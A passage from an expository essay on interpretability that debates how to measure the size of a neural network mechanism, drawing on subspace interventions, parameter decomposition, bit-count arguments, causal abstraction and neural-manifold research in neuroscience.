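The method also separated the model's own knowledge from information in the prompt in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose state has 1,536 dimensions. When a prompt falsely states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then asks for his field, the model follows the prompt about 60% of the time. Replacing the values in a 256-dimensional subspace with those from a prompt about an invented person removed the model's own knowledge, and it then followed the false statement every time. A different subspace, with 64 dimensions, affected how the model used the prompt but did not affect its own knowledge.

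The sizes of the subspaces are less informative than their separation. The merging starts with 32-dimensional subspaces, so every subspace in these language models has at least 32 dimensions, even if its variable needs only one. The division also describes only what each layer holds. Huang and Hahn propose using the weights to determine which subspaces each head reads from and writes to, which would join the subspaces into a circuit that applies to all inputs. They haven't built such a circuit, so the size of the maps between subspaces is still unknown.

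### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition measures the maps more directly by splitting the weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) expresses each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts uvᵀ, so each part again reads one direction and writes one direction. Unlike singular vectors, these directions need not be perpendicular, and a matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns.

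Training splits the original matrix into parts that sum to it, with as few as possible needed on any one input. A small auxiliary network predicts the importance g of each part on each input, from 0 to 1. Training multiplies each part by a random number between g and 1, and penalizes both changes in the model's output and large values of g. A part can have an importance of 0 only if removing any amount of it, together with other unneeded parts, leaves the output the same.

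One test of the method used a small network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, spreading each function over several neurons. For each of its 100 inputs x, the network should output x + ReLU(x). The method split the neurons' input matrix into 100 parts, one for each function. It split their output matrix into 50 parts that are active together, so they effectively form one part of rank 50.

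For a single function, the map into the neurons is therefore as simple as possible, even though it involves many neurons. The map out is much larger, but all 100 functions share it, so the size of one function depends on how much of the shared matrix is counted as part of that function. The count also depends on the method. An earlier version split the outgoing matrix into about 100 parts, one for each function. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute that split to a poor choice of how many parts to allow on each input.

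In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Besides removing random amounts of the unneeded parts, they searched for the removals that would damage the output most. This makes it harder to overlook parts that cancel each other. If two parts push the output equally in opposite directions, removing only one changes the output even though removing both does not, so both count as needed.

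After training, 9,972 parts were in use. On average, 205 of them, or 2.1%, were needed at any one token position. The number needed per layer ranged from 19 in the second layer to 92 in the last. In attention layers, a part typically spans several heads, like the name-position signal in GPT-2.

Those 205 parts reproduce the model only roughly. With the rest removed, the loss on new text rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Removing some combinations of the parts marked as unneeded also harms the output. The harmful combinations found in a short search changed the output probabilities moderately, but those found in a search eight times as long changed them so much that they no longer resembled the originals.

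The decomposition gives a short description of what the model does at one token, but its full list of parts is about as large as the original weights. A part takes 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix of this model and 3,840 in an MLP matrix, so the average of 205 parts per token takes between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, or 1–3% of the roughly 28 million weights that the method decomposed. All 9,972 parts together take between 15 and 38 million.

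The lookup table had the same property, with one active neuron per input and 10,000 in total. But the language model reuses its parts far more. An average part is needed at about one position in 50, while each neuron in the table was active for one input in 10,000. The relevant count for a single variable is between the number of parts needed at one token and the number in the whole model. It would include every part that helps write or read the variable's subspace on any input where the variable matters.

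## Whether few dimensions spread over many neurons count as compact

Suppose a behavior depends on one direction that draws on thousands of neurons, and the direction has passed every check that the effect is the model's own. People can still disagree about whether the mechanism is small, because "size" can mean three things:

- how many numbers the site passes on for each input
- how many bits it takes to say where in the state those numbers are
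- how much machinery produces the numbers and uses them

The subspace dimension k is the number of values passed on per input. It doesn't measure the amount of information, since one coordinate can hold a yes or no (one bit) or any of 10,000 values (about 13 bits). A component count is a better, though still rough, measure of how many weights the mechanism uses. Each attention head in GPT-2 small has about 197,000 weights, so the 26 heads used to choose between two names contain about 5.1 million.

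Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, studied a network in which the three quantities differ widely. The network predicts the paths of two moving objects step by step from a 192-dimensional state. Changing the state once, within a fixed four-dimensional subspace, makes the network predict the next twelve steps as if an object had a different velocity. Each edit therefore writes four numbers into the state. Specifying the four directions and the formula for the four numbers takes 820 numbers, and the network that turns the edited state into a prediction has about 496,000 parameters.

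The change also mostly leaves the subspace within one step, after which only 1–14% of its squared length remained there, depending on the trained network. Between 87% and 97% lay in a different small subspace, which Chen and Liu calculated by following the original four directions through the network's derivatives. That subspace varies with the objects' positions and velocities, so no fixed set of four directions describes the later steps. Chen and Liu conclude that a compact intervention does not imply a compact state.

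### How many bits it takes to name a direction

In a layer with d = 4,096 neurons, a 4,096-bit code can identify any set of neurons by assigning 1 to each neuron in the set and 0 to each neuron outside it. Small sets have a shorter code. There are about 2⁶⁷³ ways to choose exactly 100 of the neurons, so about 670 bits are enough to identify one choice.

A generic direction has 4,096 unrelated coordinates. At 8 bits per coordinate, writing the direction down takes 32,768 bits, almost fifty times as many as it takes to name 100 neurons.

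A k-dimensional subspace can be specified by k vectors of d numbers each, or kd numbers in total. Mixing the k vectors with one another doesn't change the subspace, so k² of those numbers are redundant and only k(d − k) are free. With k = 8, that is 32,704 numbers, or about 262,000 bits at the same precision.

The count of free numbers needed to specify a k-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space rises to a peak of 4.2 million at k = 2,048 and then falls. A subspace of 4,095 dimensions takes as few numbers to specify as a single direction, because one only has to specify the direction it leaves out.

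By this measure, one direction over thousands of neurons is larger than a list of 100 neurons. The comparison slightly favors the list, which names the neurons but doesn't specify how they combine. Adding an 8-bit weight for each neuron brings the list to about 1,470 bits. A direction that weights 100 neurons equally and gives the rest zero weight takes only the 670 bits needed to name them. A generic direction takes many bits because its thousands of coordinates follow no pattern.

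One reply is that a direction may not need 8 bits per coordinate. Suppose two states differ only along the true direction and later layers respond only to that direction. A swap along an approximate direction then has c² times the full effect, where c is the cosine similarity between the two. One factor of c comes from measuring the difference between the states and the other from moving the state. With the most efficient code, naming a direction that keeps a share s of the effect takes about

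(d/2) · log₂(1/(1 − s)) bits.

| What one has to name, with d = 4,096 | Bits |
|---|---|
| 100 neurons | 670 |
| 100 neurons with an 8-bit weight for each | 1,470 |
| A direction that keeps 50% of the effect | 2,050 |
| Any set of neurons | 4,096 |
| A direction that keeps 90% of the effect | 6,800 |
| A direction at 8 bits per coordinate | 32,800 |
| An 8-dimensional subspace at 8 bits per number | 262,000 |

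Tolerating a 10% loss shortens the description of a direction to about a fifth of its length, which is still ten times the length needed to name 100 neurons. Keeping only the sign of each coordinate preserves about 64% of a typical direction's effect, and the description is then as long as that of an arbitrary set of neurons. But rounding error also moves the state in directions unrelated to the variable, so a swap that must leave other variables unchanged may need more precision.

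The other reply is that a short recipe may specify the direction. "Average the layer-18 states for each answer and subtract" takes fewer than 100 characters, or under 800 bits, and anyone with the network and the inputs can use it to recompute all 4,096 coordinates. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, such a recipe is exact if every source state differs from its base state by some multiple of one vector, because swapping along the mean difference is then the same as swapping the whole state. Otherwise, the recipe is only an approximation.

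A short procedure for finding a direction is good evidence that the direction isn't arbitrary. It doesn't settle which measure is smaller, because sets of neurons can have short procedures too. Feucht and colleagues picked out their 28 addition neurons with one rule and one threshold. A direction that only DAS can find requires a longer procedure, which includes the proposed algorithm, the training pairs and the random starting point.

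### The case for calling it compact

The bit counts above rest on the assumption that the neurons' own axes are the natural way to describe a state. Geiger and colleagues reject that assumption. They call the choice of axes in their two-neuron network arbitrary, and they attribute the failure to find p in a single neuron to looking along the wrong axes. A variable that lies along a single direction is one-dimensional, even if moving in that direction changes the activations of both neurons.

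This argument is good in the residual stream, where 100 coordinates are easy to name only because we happen to write the state in those coordinates. It is much weaker inside an MLP, where the neurons' own axes matter. It also doesn't change the number of attention heads involved, since the same heads read from and write to the stream however we rotate it. So the argument removes one reason for calling the mechanism large, but it gives no count of the components involved.

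Others defend compactness by pointing to what a researcher can do with the variable. Wu and colleagues judge an explanation by how well it lets them control the model. They argue that when IIA is 100%, the algorithm faithfully explains the network under the interventions they tested. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give this view a philosophical basis in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They follow an account in which explaining something means finding what makes a difference to it, working out what would happen if things were different, and gaining some control over it.

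A mechanism can be compact for the purpose of changing an answer but large for other purposes. Anyone who knows the name-position direction in GPT-2 small can often predict which name the model will output after a swap, without following hundreds of separate activations. But the direction helps only with questions about that variable. A researcher can't use it alone to predict what will happen if a particular head fails or if the sentence contains a third name.

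The most ambitious argument is that the algorithm itself is the explanation. After DAS reached an IIA of 100% on the object-matching task, Geiger and colleagues described the remaining difference between the network and the algorithm as "one of implementation". On this view, listing the neurons that carry a variable is like listing the transistors that run a sorting program. The list may be correct, but it doesn't help explain how the program sorts.

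Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the idea with a small network for a similar matching task. The network has thirteen variables: four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and an output. The algorithm has seven: four inputs, two variables for whether each pair of inputs matches, and the answer. Each match variable corresponds to two neurons in the first hidden layer, and its value depends on whether their activations are equal. The algorithm has no variable for the second hidden layer, but it correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the variables it includes.

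This is a reasonable way to explain a computation, but it doesn't make k the measure of size. The seven-variable algorithm is simple because the same short rule, "are these two equal?", connects its variables at every step. An algorithm that used the lookup table of 10,000 unrelated values would be long, even with a single one-dimensional variable. If the algorithm is the explanation, its size has to include its rules as well as its variables.

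### The case against

At the last state, k is 1 for a yes-or-no answer, whether the network applies one rule or looks the answer up in a table with a million entries. With m possible answers, m − 1 directions are enough.

Wu and colleagues made a related point about the directions trained on single pairs of facts, noting that an algorithm that simply returns the answer is an abstraction of any model that gives that answer. Simple tasks can have a similar effect throughout a network. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (2026) found activity with only two or three dimensions in recurrent networks trained on a standard set of cognitive tasks, probably because the networks only had to represent the angle of a response and switch that representation on and off.

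The output argument is decisive for the answer itself, but researchers can keep it from applying to intermediate variables by choosing pairs for which the algorithm predicts an answer that neither input gives by itself, as in the months example. The argument also doesn't apply to the name-position direction, because the name that direction should produce never appears in the source sentence.

A second objection is that the researcher chooses the variable, and that choice largely determines the dimension. Wu and colleagues searched for a single name-position direction because the variable has only two values. They therefore assumed a dimension of 1 and measured how well one direction worked. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, note that researchers have no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test. Researchers propose a few by hand from a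 vast number of possibilities.

Proposing a variable doesn't guarantee that the search for it will succeed. The same search for name position scored close to 0% at most other sites, so it could have failed at layer 8 too. But success there doesn't show that the researcher's variables are the only ones that fit.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example in which two sets of variables fit equally well. One algorithm for the matching task records whether the first pair matches and whether the second pair matches, then compares the two. Another records whether the first pair matches and what the final answer is, then outputs that answer. You can calculate each set from the other. For instance, if the first pair matches and the answer is "true", the second pair must match too.

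An alignment map that can compare two coordinates can turn a description in which a layer holds only the two intermediate results into one in which it already holds the finished answer, and vice versa. A layer that has finished the computation could therefore pass for one that has not. A rotation cannot do this, because the comparison isn't linear. Counting variables would not distinguish the two descriptions, because both have two variables.

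The third objection is that k leaves out the components that write and read the variable, such as the twelve heads in layer 8 that write to the name-position direction. Wu and colleagues saw no conflict between so many heads and a variable that fits in one dimension, and they were right, because the heads' contributions add up along that one direction.

The objection is correct as a claim about the whole computation, and it also applies to the algorithmic view. The usual definition of causal abstraction requires only that corresponding interventions have corresponding effects. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) propose a stricter version in which each rule of the algorithm must also correspond to an identifiable arrangement of parts in the network. Under this version, someone who claimed that a model computes name position would have to show which heads compute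 it and how. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical examples of abstraction meet the stricter condition.

### Whether a smallest size exists when many mechanisms pass

These arguments all assume there is one mechanism to measure. Méloux and colleagues tested that assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's behavior perfectly on its own. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as sets of logic gates, or 45,543 in total.

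Starting from the algorithm gave a similar result. The paper tested two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways of matching them to groups of neurons with an IIA of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm and not counting matches that were only narrower versions of others. The search considered only groups of neurons, so allowing rotated subspaces could only have added matches.

When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches between algorithm and network rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four gates. Language models learn many tasks, so they may have fewer alternative interpretations than their size suggests, but nobody can list them in a network that large.

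The smallest number of parts among circuits that pass a test is well defined, even if many circuits share that number. But the number depends on the test and may not describe everything the network does.

Suppose two neurons each hold a copy of p, which is 0 or 1, and the network answers "true" if their sum exceeds 0.5. Either neuron is enough when the other is set to zero, so there are two smallest circuits, each with one neuron. But if an interchange intervention swaps only one neuron when p is 1 in the base and 0 in the source, the other neuron stays at 1 and the answer stays "true". Changing the answer therefore requires swapping both neurons, or only one dimension if its direction is between 15 and 75 degrees from either neuron's axis.

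So the same mechanism has a size of one neuron, two neurons or one dimension, and each figure is correct for its own test. The one-neuron figure leaves out the second copy, although both copies are active on every input. The size of the smallest circuit will generally be an undercount when a network has duplicates or backups.

Size also can't identify the true mechanism among the candidates that pass the tests. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, simplicity didn't single out one explanation, and they ask whether one should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it uses one more node. They describe two responses. A researcher who wants only prediction and control can accept several explanations, as physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions. A researcher who wants the true mechanism needs stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation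 to account for every part of the network's state.

In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) studied concepts that each occupy a block of several coordinates. They proved that any reversible change of coordinates within a block preserves the meaning of an intervention on the whole block, as long as the correspondence between blocks and concepts is updated. Mixing coordinates from different blocks breaks at least one possible abstraction. This supports measuring a whole subspace rather than its individual directions. But the theorem assumes a division into blocks, so it can't show which division is right.

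### The same dispute in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have debated a similar question for years. When they record many neurons at once, the activity often stays close to a neural manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. Barack and Krakauer, in *Two views on the cognitive brain*, argue that specific neurons and their connections can explain cognition only to a limited extent. Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023), in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*, reply that manifolds and circuits are inseparable. They argue that a manifold without its circuit is only a description and doesn't yield testable predictions.

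Their best example is the sense of direction in flies and mice. In both animals, the activity of the relevant neurons forms a ring, and the position on the ring gives the direction the head is facing. In the fly, the neurons themselves lie in a circle, and researchers have mapped their connections one by one, confirming a mechanism that theorists had proposed more than twenty years earlier. In the mouse, the neurons are scattered over several brain regions, and the circuit is still unknown. In models, different patterns of connections can produce the same ring. Knowing that the activity has one dimension therefore doesn't tell us which circuit produces it, and the same is true in a language model.

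Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality*, distinguishes three meanings of "dimension" using the example of grid cells, which help rats keep track of where they are. Researchers recorded more than 100 of these cells, which gives more than 100 dimensions if each cell counts as one. The activity lay mostly in a flat subspace of about six dimensions, and within that subspace it followed the surface of a doughnut, which has two. Perich considers all three counts valid and warns that none fully describes how complex the computation is.

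With rotations, k corresponds to the six, because a rotation can isolate only flat subspaces. The same distinction applies to addition in Llama, where the sum is a single quantity but the circles that represent it take up eleven dimensions. Langdon and colleagues add that a ring can take up very many flat dimensions if each neuron responds only to a narrow range of angles. In that case k would be large even though the variable is one angle.

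The connections behind such a ring can still have a short description. In the standard model, every neuron has the same pattern of connections, shifted around the circle. For 1,000 neurons, one row of 1,000 numbers determines all 1,000,000 connections, even though the connection matrix may have a high rank. So k can overstate the size of a mechanism, as in this model, as well as understate it, as in a lookup table that writes to one direction.

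Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, tried to measure variables and connections together. They trained a recurrent network of 50 units to judge either the color or the motion of a stimulus, depending on a cue. They fitted a circuit of eight nodes to the network's activity, with two nodes for the cue, four for the stimulus and two for the choice. The circuit accounted for 96% of the variance in that activity. Its cue nodes suppress the stimulus feature that doesn't matter on that trial.

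Langdon and Engel changed the large network's connections along the patterns that the small circuit identified, and the network's choices changed as the circuit predicted. This confirmed that the network suppresses the irrelevant feature, although methods that only look for directions correlated with each variable had suggested that such networks barely do. The fit requires only that the eight directions interact with each other as the small circuit describes, so the full set of connections need not have low rank.

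This comes closer to justifying a claim of compactness than a dimension count does, because it includes how the variables affect one another. The eight nodes have 64 possible connections, compared with 2,500 among the 50 units, and linking the nodes to the units takes another 400 numbers. But the network had six inputs and two outputs and had learned only one task. Langdon and Engel note that the dimension of such a network's activity is usually close to its number of inputs and outputs, so eight nodes may be enough as much because the task is simple as because the network solves it economically.
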